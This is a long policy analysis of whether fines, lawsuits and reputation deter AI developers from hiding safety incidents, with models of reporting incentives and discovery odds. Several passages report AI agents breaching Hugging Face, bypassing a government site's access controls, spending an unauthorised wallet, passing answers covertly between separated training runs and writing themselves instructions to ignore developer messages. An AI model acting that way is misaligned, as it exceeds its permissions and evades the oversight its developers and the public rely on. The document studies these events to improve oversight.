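Whether reputation and lawsuits deter more than fines probably depends on the incident. Customers have an obvious interest in learning that a model deceives the people who operate it, but they have less reason to punish a developer for hiding the theft of a model's weights, even if the thief goes on to hurt many people. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that penalties should be much greater when misconduct harms third parties, because the market does so little to punish it. If they are right, legislators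 need large fines for incidents that harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

### Honest companies suffer too

The main objection to relying on reputation is that the public also punishes companies that disclose their incidents. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) argues that fear for their reputations discourages developers from sharing incidents, especially when they can't trust competitors to do the same. Each developer would benefit from learning about the others' accidents, but the first to disclose one looks like the only developer with a problem.

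In the reporting condition, reputational damage therefore increases both K and L, and only L deters silence. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would lose 2% of its value if it disclosed an incident, and 3% if someone discovered that it had hidden one. Being caught would lose the company $3 billion, but it would lose $2 billion of that (K) even if it reported the incident. Leaving aside the fine, the company does better by reporting only if its chance of being caught is above 67%. If the public became twice as angry about AI incidents, K and L would both double and the threshold would still be 67%.

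*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares cyber-attacks that listed companies hid with attacks they disclosed. Shares fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack the company had hidden, and by about 0.7% when the company had disclosed the attack itself. If the attacks were otherwise alike, disclosing an attack would, on average, cost shareholders less than hiding it whenever the chance of discovery was above about 19%.

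Managers tended to disclose the milder attacks and hide the more serious ones, so some of the 3.6% is damage from a worse attack, which a company that disclosed the attack would have suffered too. Nobody knows exactly how much. If disclosing one of the serious attacks would have cost 2.5%, for example, the threshold would be 69% instead of 19%.

The managers don't seem to have found the threat very frightening. Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclosed attacks when investors already thought an attack about 40% likely. Lawsuits gave them little reason to be more open, because plaintiffs sue after almost every data breach that becomes public, whether or not the company tried to hide it. A company that keeps a breach secret avoids being sued.

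Many of these companies chose to stay silent even though they had share prices to protect and lawyers to warn them. This seriously weakens the view that reputation makes fines unnecessary.

### How confidential reports change the choice

A company's reputation suffers only if people hear about the incident. Avin and colleagues suggest letting developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require reports. Under the state laws, officials know which developer filed a report, but the report stays out of the public records, which similarly limits the harm to the developer's reputation.

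How much this helps depends on how likely the report is to become public anyway. If that probability is m, and we ignore the cost of preparing the report and answering officials' questions, reporting costs mK on average, while silence still costs q(K + F + L). With no fine and no concealment loss, the company reports if m is no more than q, meaning it believes its secret is at least as safe with the state as it would be if it told no one. A concealment loss as large as K would double the risk it would tolerate. With q at 10%, it would report even if it thought the report had nearly a 20% chance of getting out.

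However, confidentiality can also reduce L. An outsider who learns of an incident can't look up whether the developer reported it, and the developer can let people assume that it did. In the RubyGems case, the public learned from a European Commission spokesperson that no formal report existed.

Much of the concealment loss may therefore depend on officials announcing that a company broke the rules, which they normally do when they impose a penalty. In the British study, share prices moved in response to these announcements. So even if L is much larger than F, a state that never brings a case may lose most of the deterrence from L too. A $1 million fine could cost a developer far more than $1 million, but only if an attorney general imposes it and the public learns why.

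### What happened to OpenAI after July 2026

OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face attack are the best available test of what an AI developer loses through publicity. Hugging Face had announced the breach first, so the disclosures were not entirely voluntary.

OpenAI's staff told a security conference in August that they had spent 3 million hours of processing time on the company's investigation and examined more than 7 billion logs. Infrastructure experts valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million a safe estimate, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. One of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", a slowdown that could easily have cost more than the investigation.

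Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing as compensation, and for a full record of what the agents had done. The computing would cost a hundred times California's maximum fine for a missed report. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

OpenAI eventually got some credit for openness. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Penligent, an AI cybersecurity company, had listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not yet disclosed, including how the model got out and what it had accessed. After the more detailed conference talk, Forlini found many people praising the company's candour, even though some of the new details alarmed them. This suggests that a partial disclosure can do a company much of the harm of a full one and bring less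 of the benefit.

In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The suit relies on a new state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The group wants a court order to prevent further hacking (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. In November California sued too, and the company complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

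Both suits arose from the attack, which OpenAI had disclosed, so they belong mainly in K. A developer deciding whether to report its next incident could reasonably see them as a reason to avoid publicity. The nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI already knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If earlier incidents can support such a claim, both hiding them and having a written record of them are dangerous.

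The political response affected the whole industry. Members of Congress have debated stronger controls since July, and the EU sent questions to several developers. Anthropic found its own intrusions when it searched its records after the attack. When the whole industry shares the blame, the company at fault loses less ground to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was still confident enough to visit Washington the week after the disclosure to press for a speedy rollout of its latest model.

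Customers don't appear to have left in large numbers. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by more than 20% in July, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Most of July had passed before the disclosure, but revenue for the whole third quarter was about 50% higher than in the second. Business customers, who have the most reason to worry about a rogue agent, came to provide more than half of revenue, which OpenAI had expected only by the end of the year. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, among the products behind that growth.

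Investors were not deterred either. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026), and by November there was talk of a $1.4 trillion valuation.

The incident may still have cost OpenAI money. Demand for AI was growing so fast that the company could have lost many customers and still grown. If the incident had reduced a $1.4 trillion valuation by 1%, the loss would be $14 billion, or 14,000 times California's maximum fine, but it would be undetectable in these figures.

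Bad news about OpenAI would be equally hard to interpret, because its recent setbacks can all be explained without the Hugging Face attack. In August, the company was already struggling to keep up with its main rival (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*). Prices for leading US models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July, amid competition from cheaper Chinese models. In October, AI shares dropped after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Blake attributes part of that revision to a difference in accounting.

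OpenAI's experience is also of little use for estimating L, because the company acknowledged the attack. Estimating L would require a case in which a developer was caught hiding an incident, and ideally a similar developer that reported one. The RubyGems episode comes closest, but its facts are still in dispute.

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and classified the responses reported in them. They had to add categories to an existing list, including legal enforcement, financial and market measures, and "avoidance and denial". So lawsuits and market pressure do follow some AI failures, and some organisations respond to publicity by denying the problem. But news coverage can't show how well lawsuits and market pressure deter organisations from hiding incidents, because it leaves out the cases where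 hiding them worked.

Anthropic's listing should make better evidence possible, because economists can now use its daily share price to measure how investors react to its next disclosure, or to the discovery that it failed to make one.

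## The case that harsher penalties lead firms to report less

The threat of lawsuits and bad publicity may stop a company from hiding an incident it knows about, but it can also make the company wary of finding one. Fines may have the same effect. A company can leave a strange episode uninvestigated, define it so narrowly that the law doesn't cover it, or hand the inquiry to lawyers who keep the findings confidential. These are all forms of *defensive non-reporting*.

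A heavy penalty for an incident gives a company a reason not to report it, while a heavy penalty for failing to report can give it a reason not to investigate or keep detailed records. People who warn that harsher penalties reduce reporting often overlook this difference. California, New York and Illinois fine companies for reporting failures, so the main worry about their laws is that companies will fail to investigate incidents or will keep poor records.

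### Penalties for the incident itself

A surprisingly large share of firms meet pollution standards even though they can expect only low penalties for breaking them. *Truth or Consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) explains this with a model in which firms must report their own violations and the regulator can enforce the standard. Under plausible conditions, lower fines for polluting lead more firms to comply. The cheapest way to hold total pollution at a given level is to set the fine for polluting at zero.

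In this argument, a firm that has broken the pollution standard must either admit it or lie. If it admits the violation, it pays the pollution fine and the regulator makes it clean up. If it lies, it pays only if an inspector finds out, and then it also pays a penalty for lying. Cutting the pollution fine lowers the cost of admitting the violation by the full amount of the cut, but it lowers the average cost of lying by much less, because liars often escape detection. More firms therefore admit violations, and the regulator can make them stop polluting.

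Suppose, ignoring cleanup costs, that inspectors catch one lying firm in ten and fine it 40 for lying on top of the fine for polluting. If the pollution fine is 10, an honest firm pays 10 and a lying firm pays 5 on average. If the regulator cuts the pollution fine to 2, an honest firm pays 2 and a lying firm pays 4.20 on average. The fine for lying must stay substantial, because if the regulator also cut it to 10, a lying firm would pay only 1.20 on average and firms would go back to lying.

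This argument counts against penalties that add to the cost of exposure, K. It gives no reason to reduce the fine for silence, which must be higher when K is higher. In AI, the argument applies most directly to the European Commission's possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over how they assessed risks. A developer with an undisclosed incident could conclude that reporting it would invite a similar case.

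Forgiving incidents also weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. In the pollution model, the regulator makes up for this by forcing firms to clean up. The Commission can demand corrective measures from an AI developer, but SB 53 gives California no comparable power to make a developer fix its model. Leniency towards the incident itself is therefore easier to justify in Europe.

### Reasons not to look

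California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and those in New York and Illinois can start once it has a reasonable belief that one occurred. The argument that harsh fines discourage investigation depends on these rules:

1. A company has no duty to report an incident that it neither knows about nor has grounds to believe in.
2. It often has to investigate an odd episode to learn whether the law covers it.
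3. Once it knows, it must either report the incident and bear K, or keep quiet and risk the fine and the concealment loss too.
4. If the episode comes to light before the company has looked into it, the company bears K but has not broken the reporting rule.
5. A higher fine for silence therefore makes knowledge more expensive, and some companies will prefer to do without it.

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, developed the underlying idea in her work on corporate crime. US law can hold a company liable for its employees' crimes even if it tried to prevent them. Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that this liability can discourage companies from policing their staff. A securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls will deter some fraud, but prosecutors can use the recordings against the firm when fraud happens anyway.

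Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, use an example to show how monitoring employees can increase the fines a firm expects to pay. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the firm pays one fine on average. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the firm pays one and a half fines on average, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine increases the extra amount the firm expects to pay if it monitors.

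The effect on AI developers is more limited, because a developer that reports an incident on time pays no fine for silence, whereas the firm in that example pays for the offence even if it comes forward. Suppose that K = 10, the chance of being caught is 10%, there is no concealment loss, and investigating an episode is worth 3 to the company because it can then fix the model. Suppose also that if the company doesn't investigate, the episode is just as likely to come out but brings no fine.

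| Fine for silence (F) | Investigate and stay silent | Investigate and report | Don't investigate | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 7 | 1 | Investigate and stay silent |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 1 | Investigate and stay silent |
| 40 | 2 | 7 | 1 | Don't investigate |
| 90 | 7 | 7 | 1 | Don't investigate |
| 200 | 18 | 7 | 1 | Don't investigate |

With no fine, the company hides the incident but fixes the model. A fine of 40 is worse than no fine, because the company still does not report and no longer fixes the model. Raising the fine above 90 does no further harm, because the company can always report instead. A fine can add at most K(1 − q), which is 9 here, to the cost of knowing.

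The cost of reporting matters more than the size of the fine. If a confidential report cost the company 2 instead of 10, investigating and reporting would come to −1, which is better than not investigating. Any fine above 10 would then make it report.

Suppose, as before, that exposure would cost Anthropic $15.6 million and that the chance of being caught is 10%. California's $1 million fine then adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost of knowing about an incident, and a large developer is unlikely to stop monitoring its models to save that amount. An EU fine of $140 million or more could add about $14 million, which might be enough to discourage some investigations. The risk that companies will avoid looking for incidents is therefore a weak argument for keeping the state caps where they are, and a better one for making reports less costly before raising fines substantially.

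Anthropic's late discovery of its own models' intrusions supports both sides. It shows that a developer can have evidence of an incident without knowing it happened. But Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found, even though California had set a fine for failing to report.

A developer that does investigate can still decide that the event doesn't qualify as a reportable incident. A higher fine makes it worth paying more for a legal opinion that supports this decision. Such an opinion is easier to get when the definition is vague, as the EU's definition of a serious incident is.

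### Inquiries run by lawyers

American courts generally can't force a company to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, or documents prepared because it expects a lawsuit. Both protections can extend to technical experts the lawyers hire. A company that fears liability therefore has a reason to let outside lawyers run its investigation of an incident. Because a judge might reject their claim to confidentiality, the lawyers also have a reason to keep damaging conclusions out of writing. The company then learns less from the incident, and later investigators have fewer written findings to use.

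A fine for failing to report can strengthen these motives. To prove a reporting failure in California, the state would have to show that the company had discovered a critical safety incident and when it did so. An engineer's dated memo describing the incident would be strong evidence of both.

The best evidence that this happens comes from firms' responses to cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. It finds that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements, and increasingly tell them to write no final report. Lawyers also often refuse to give regulators and police any written account of the breach.

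The companion study *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in more detail. The researchers held 69 video interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, 28 of them with lawyers. They recruited participants through professional contacts, advertisements and cold emails, and reached 70% of the law firms that had more than two partnerships with cyber insurers. Most participants discouraged investigators from producing formal reports or writing down the steps needed to fix the problem. Some lawyers edited reports to obscure the cause of the breach.

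These studies show convincingly that the practice exists, but they can't measure how much more investigators would have written if companies had faced less liability. The lawyers also seem to have worried mainly about lawsuits, which are part of K. The interviews are therefore weak evidence on whether companies would record less if a state raised its fine for failing to report from $1 million to $10 million. An AI developer that expects lawsuits will call its lawyers whichever fine applies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response*, a guide based on thousands of breaches, suggests hiring forensic investigators through a lawyer to help keep their findings privileged.

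Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a developer can't use it to avoid filing a report. But California requires only a short statement of what happened, and a lawyer could write one that satisfies the statute without explaining why the model misbehaved.

### Errors in medicine and aviation

Doctors often blame the fear of lawsuits for their reluctance to admit mistakes. In 2006 Thomas Gallagher and colleagues published a survey of 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada. Nearly all supported telling patients about serious errors, and attitudes were similar in the two countries even though the risk of being sued is lower in Canada. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. But the survey measured only doctors' stated views, and people may be less candid when they have a real error to admit.

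The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of admitting errors and offering compensation where they were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that monthly lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The policy may not explain the whole drop, because the study had no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period. Still, the result suggests that admitting errors can reduce K if it comes with an offer of compensation.

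These two studies are a reason not to assume that people hide errors mainly because they fear liability, though neither is about fines for failing to report to a regulator. Shame and professional habits may matter as much, and changing a fine would do little about those.

Aviation has the best-known reporting system that relies on protection instead of punishment. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood its approach instructions and hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

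The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names before sharing what it learns. According to a summary by the technology company TinyFish, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

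NASA has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe and useful to do so. The total doesn't show what share of mistakes they report. It also doesn't show how much the system has reduced accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Most reports come from individuals protecting their licences, and an AI company worried about losing customers or hurting its share price would gain less from a waived fine.

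The FAA also kept penalties. A pilot who breaks a rule and doesn't report it can still face a fine or lose a licence, and that threat is part of why the waiver is valuable. The aviation system is therefore a good argument for leniency towards people who report, but not towards those who stay silent.

### Could developers report too much?

A high fine can also make firms report too much. US banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and the government can fine them for missing one but doesn't fine them for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows that a large enough fine will make banks report so many transactions that the reports stop being useful.

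In the model, a bank watches a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. Suppose 100 transactions in every 1,000 are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal flags 90 of the 100 criminal transactions and 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only those 180, half of its reports are of money laundering. If it reports all 1,000, only a tenth are, and the government knows no more than it would with no reports.

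The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. Suppose each report costs $100 to file and the government uncovers a tenth of the money laundering that banks fail to report. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, a fine above $2,000 makes it worth reporting flagged transactions. A fine above $82,000 makes it worth reporting every transaction, because even an unflagged one has a 1 in 82 chance of being criminal.

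US figures fit this pattern. Fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, more than twice as fast as in the late 1990s, while money laundering prosecutions declined after 1999. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and nobody can measure the amount of money laundering precisely.

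*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased and their quality fell in most of the countries it compared, but not in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied more on educating banks than on punishing them.

Italian evidence is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. They matched inspected banks with similar uninspected ones and estimated that an inspection raised the number of reports by 18%. Reports that the authorities rated as high-risk also increased, so banks weren't just filing more low-value reports. The increase came from inspections that led to some action against the bank, but the study counts anything from a letter of reprimand to a fine as an action,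 so it can't show what very large fines would do.

A handful of AI developers could hardly overwhelm a regulator with reports the way thousands of banks can. Ten developers filing one report a week each would produce 520 a year, whereas Italian banks filed 53,745 in 2013. An official who didn't understand a developer's report could also call the company and ask. Takáts's model assumes that banks can't pass on everything they know, but that limit is much less of a problem with so few companies.

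AI developers also have a stronger reason than banks to avoid needless reports, because they report on themselves rather than on customers and bear at least part of K each time. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for every report to discourage needless ones, and K already works like such a fee for developers. The reporting triggers in current state laws are also narrow.

Companies would be more likely to over-report if the law covered near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. A company running millions of AI agents might log thousands of those a day, and an automated system could send them all to the state. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading developers, warns that confusing incident reporting with general information sharing could produce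 systems "too broad to be actionable". The concern is reasonable, although the Forum's members have an interest in narrower duties. A regulator could ask for immediate reports of the most serious near misses and a periodic summary of the rest.

### Making companies look and keep records

A legislature can deal with deliberate ignorance by requiring companies to monitor their models. Arlen and Kraakman return to the firm with five wrongdoers and suppose that it is fined only if it failed to monitor properly. If the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, the firm expects to pay less by monitoring, because it then pays only for the monitoring, even if it finds more wrongdoing.

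Proper monitoring is hard to define. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a badly chosen or uncertain standard will lead firms to monitor too much or too little, though they think even a poor standard is usually better than liability that discourages monitoring altogether. SB 53 leaves much of the choice to developers, because it holds them to frameworks they write themselves. A developer could avoid violations by promising very little. A legal minimum for monitoring during training and testing, which OpenAI has asked California to set, would make that harder.

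Record-keeping rules would help with investigations run by lawyers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an AI agent to its operator. The attack on Hugging Face shows why tracing matters. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but the public did not learn that OpenAI's models were responsible until 21 July. If a developer keeps no usable logs, outsiders may never be able to trace an attack to its models.

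Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping companies' incident investigations confidential, whether or not a lawyer ran them, but requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write frank reports without working through a law firm, and the authorities would still receive the facts.

Another approach is to punish companies for missing incidents they should have known about. Even under the reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois, a company that collects no information may have no grounds to believe an incident occurred. Under a "should have known" rule, the reporting deadline would start when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have found the incident.

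Such a rule can make a larger fine encourage investigation instead of discouraging it. In the earlier example, K = 10, q = 0.1 and investigating is worth 3 to the company. Suppose that when an uninvestigated incident comes out, the state can prove half the time that the company should have known about it. With a fine of 90, not investigating costs 5.5 on average, and investigating and reporting costs 7, so the company still doesn't investigate. With any fine above 120, investigating and reporting costs the least.

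A court that has seen the damage from an incident may decide that the incident was obvious. Companies that fear this may report every ambiguous episode. Legislators can limit the problem by basing penalties on intent, with little or no fine for an honest mistake and the highest fines for deliberate hiding. US criminal law already treats someone who strongly suspects a fact but deliberately avoids confirming it much like someone who knows it.

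Grading penalties by intent may lead executives to stop writing things down, because the best proof of intent is usually a company's internal messages. Lawmakers could keep companies from benefiting from missing records by letting courts assume that any legally required records a company failed to keep would have counted against it.

### Protecting early reports

GovAI also recommends piloting *safe harbours*, rules that protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that regulation shield developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

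Protection for firms that report has to be large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, examines US rules that reduce a company's criminal fine if it reports its own crimes and cooperates. She argues that the reductions are too small because reporting makes punishment much more likely. The rules gave the smallest percentage discounts to large firms whose managers were involved in the crime, although the government most needs help in those cases. Crimes at listed companies lasted as long after the rules took effect as before, which suggests the rules did little to speed up detection.

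In 1999 the Justice Department began encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that policed themselves well. Arlen thinks this gave companies a much stronger reason to report their own misconduct. She still supports corporate liability, but wants companies that report to be clearly better off than those that don't.

A state could waive its own penalties for a reported AI incident and stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence. Congress did something similar for hospitals in 2005, when it made reports to patient safety organisations privileged but left ordinary medical records available to the courts. This would reduce K by less than full immunity from lawsuits would, but people harmed by an AI model could still sue, using logs and other evidence.

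The protection should end if the company leaves out important facts it knows, or waits until someone else has found the incident. A legislature could also copy the aviation system and exclude deliberate violations and accidents. Reports of the worst incidents would then be unprotected, but those incidents tend to have victims and are harder to hide. The protection would matter most for near misses and for cases where a model deceives its developers in private.

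IAPS also suggests a refundable deposit for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay it before joining and get it back in stages as long as they participated in good faith. Unlike a fine, the deposit would be paid before any incident happened. It would work only if the company cared about losing it, so for a developer of Anthropic's size it would probably need to be much larger than $1 million.

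## How likely a hidden incident is to be discovered and punished

All three views of the penalties depend on q, the probability that someone discovers a hidden incident and the authorities punish the company for not reporting it. Fines, lawsuits and lost reputation do little to deter a company that expects to keep the incident secret. Nobody has measured q for AI incidents, but there is some evidence on the individual steps between an incident and a fine.

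### Five steps to a fine

A company that hides an incident pays a fine only if all of these things happen:

- **Trace:** the event leaves some evidence outside the company.
- **Attribution:** someone connects that evidence to the company.
- **Notice:** a regulator learns about it.
- **Coverage:** the law required the company to report that kind of event.
- **Enforcement:** the regulator brings a case and wins.

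Suppose the odds are 50% for a trace, 60% for attribution, 80% for notice, 50% for coverage and 50% for enforcement, in each case assuming that the earlier steps have happened. These figures are invented, but none of them is especially gloomy. Together they give

q = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06.

The company has a 94% chance of never paying a fine, even though every step is at least as likely as not.

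There is a 30% chance that the incident leaves a trace and someone attributes it to the company, which then loses K even if it never pays a fine. With no concealment loss, the company reports if K ≤ 0.3K + 0.06F, so the fine, F, has to be at least 11.7 times K. In the earlier illustration, where exposure would cost Anthropic $15.6 million, the minimum fine is about $182 million.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, improving the least likely steps can raise q the most. If regulators were certain to notice every incident that someone had traced to a company, q would rise from 6% to 7.5%. If the law instead covered every such incident, q would double to 12%.

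### How recent incidents came to light

GovAI found in September 2026 that the public had learned of recent AI incidents only through independent researchers, disclosures by AI companies, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. Mandatory reports are missing from that list, partly because regulators keep them confidential. The list also leaves out incidents that remain hidden, so it can't be used to estimate how often hidden incidents are discovered.

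An attack on another company is likely to leave a trace, because the victim has its own logs and a reason to read them. Hugging Face shut down the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

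Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff can recognise a sophisticated attack. Other victims may notice nothing, or notice something odd without knowing who caused it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an OpenAI model that got around a government website's access controls in June and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. On 26 June, another model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September. If OpenAI had found these episodes and kept quiet, an outsider would have had trouble tracing them to the company.

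Incidents inside a laboratory are much easier to hide. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe six cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September. Some left traces outside the company, such as files that models had uploaded to public hosting services. But only OpenAI could have seen others. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board to swap answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions.

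OpenAI published these cases voluntarily. Its new procedure sets a target of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and it allows more time for complex cases involving other companies. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if a manager decides against disclosure. This makes exposure more likely at OpenAI while it keeps the policy, but a company that wanted to hide an incident could change its rules.

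By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. California says in its complaint that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts have different dates and probably different definitions, so their ratio, about a quarter, is not a reliable estimate of the share of incidents that become public.

OpenAI also did not learn of many of the 19 incidents until months later. A company that doesn't know about an incident isn't hiding it, but its failure to notice still suggests that q is low, because an outsider without access to the company's logs would probably have missed the incident too.

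### From one discovery to the next

Once an incident is public, regulators hardly need a report to learn of it. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure about the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent the company a letter on behalf of several states. California opened a formal investigation the same month. The state served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

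An investigation of one incident can uncover others, so a company with many secrets runs a bigger risk on each. Suppose a company has hidden ten incidents, and each has an independent 5% chance of coming to light. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If the first discovery leads to a subpoena that has a 50% chance of exposing all the rest, each incident's chance of exposure rises from 5% to about 23%. A company deciding whether to hide its tenth incident should therefore consider the risk that an inquiry into it would expose the other nine.

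A subpoena works only if the company answers it properly. In a lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of replying with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to describe every incident it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a state can know that a company has lost control of its models dozens of times and still lack the details needed to decide whether any of those incidents was reportable.

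### Employees and auditors

Discovery of an incident inside a laboratory will often depend on someone who knows about it telling an outsider. If three employees know and each has a 2% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. If fifty know, it is about 64%. The second figure is probably too high in practice, because companies can limit how many people know and colleagues may all stay quiet for the same reasons.

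SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but offers them no reward. Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. An AI researcher with valuable stock options would have a lot to lose by speaking up.

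Outside auditors can also raise q if they see the relevant records. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined OpenAI's data on its agents' misbehaviour. In a letter from his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had given them data from only a limited period and whether it had refused any of their requests. A company that chooses which month of logs auditors see can leave out the incidents it wants to hide, making the audit nearly useless for detecting them. Auditors with a legal right to pick their own samples could still catch a good deal.

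### When the law doesn't cover the incident

If the law does not require a report, coverage is zero, so q is also zero, however large the fine. SB 53, as California reads it, did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. The law probably does not require reports of most of the 80 losses of control either, since nobody has reported a death or injury from them.

The deception trigger doesn't require an injury, but it does require three conditions to hold together. For the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest to show. They gave no probabilities, but suppose a company's lawyers put the chance of deception at 60%, the chance that the test was not designed to elicit it at 70%, and the chance of a materially higher risk at 20%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 8%.

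Arnold and Llerena also object that the trigger depends on facts that a report is supposed to reveal. Coverage is highest for the incidents that are hardest to hide. The table illustrates this with invented odds. Its last column gives the smallest fine that makes reporting cheaper than hiding the incident, assuming there is no concealment loss and a report costs as much as exposure.

| Incident | Trace | Attribution | Notice | Coverage | Enforcement | q | Smallest fine that deters |
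|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster with many deaths | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 0.15 × K |
| Hack of another company, under California's reading | 90% | 60% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0% | None is large enough |
| The same hack under a broader law | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 22% | 2.1 × K |
| Deception that only staff see | 10% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.8% | 51 × K |

Broadening the law makes a large difference for the hack, because outsiders can already see it, but a much smaller one for deception inside a laboratory. Even if the law clearly covered every such case, q would rise only to 3.6%, and the fine would have to be about 25 times K.

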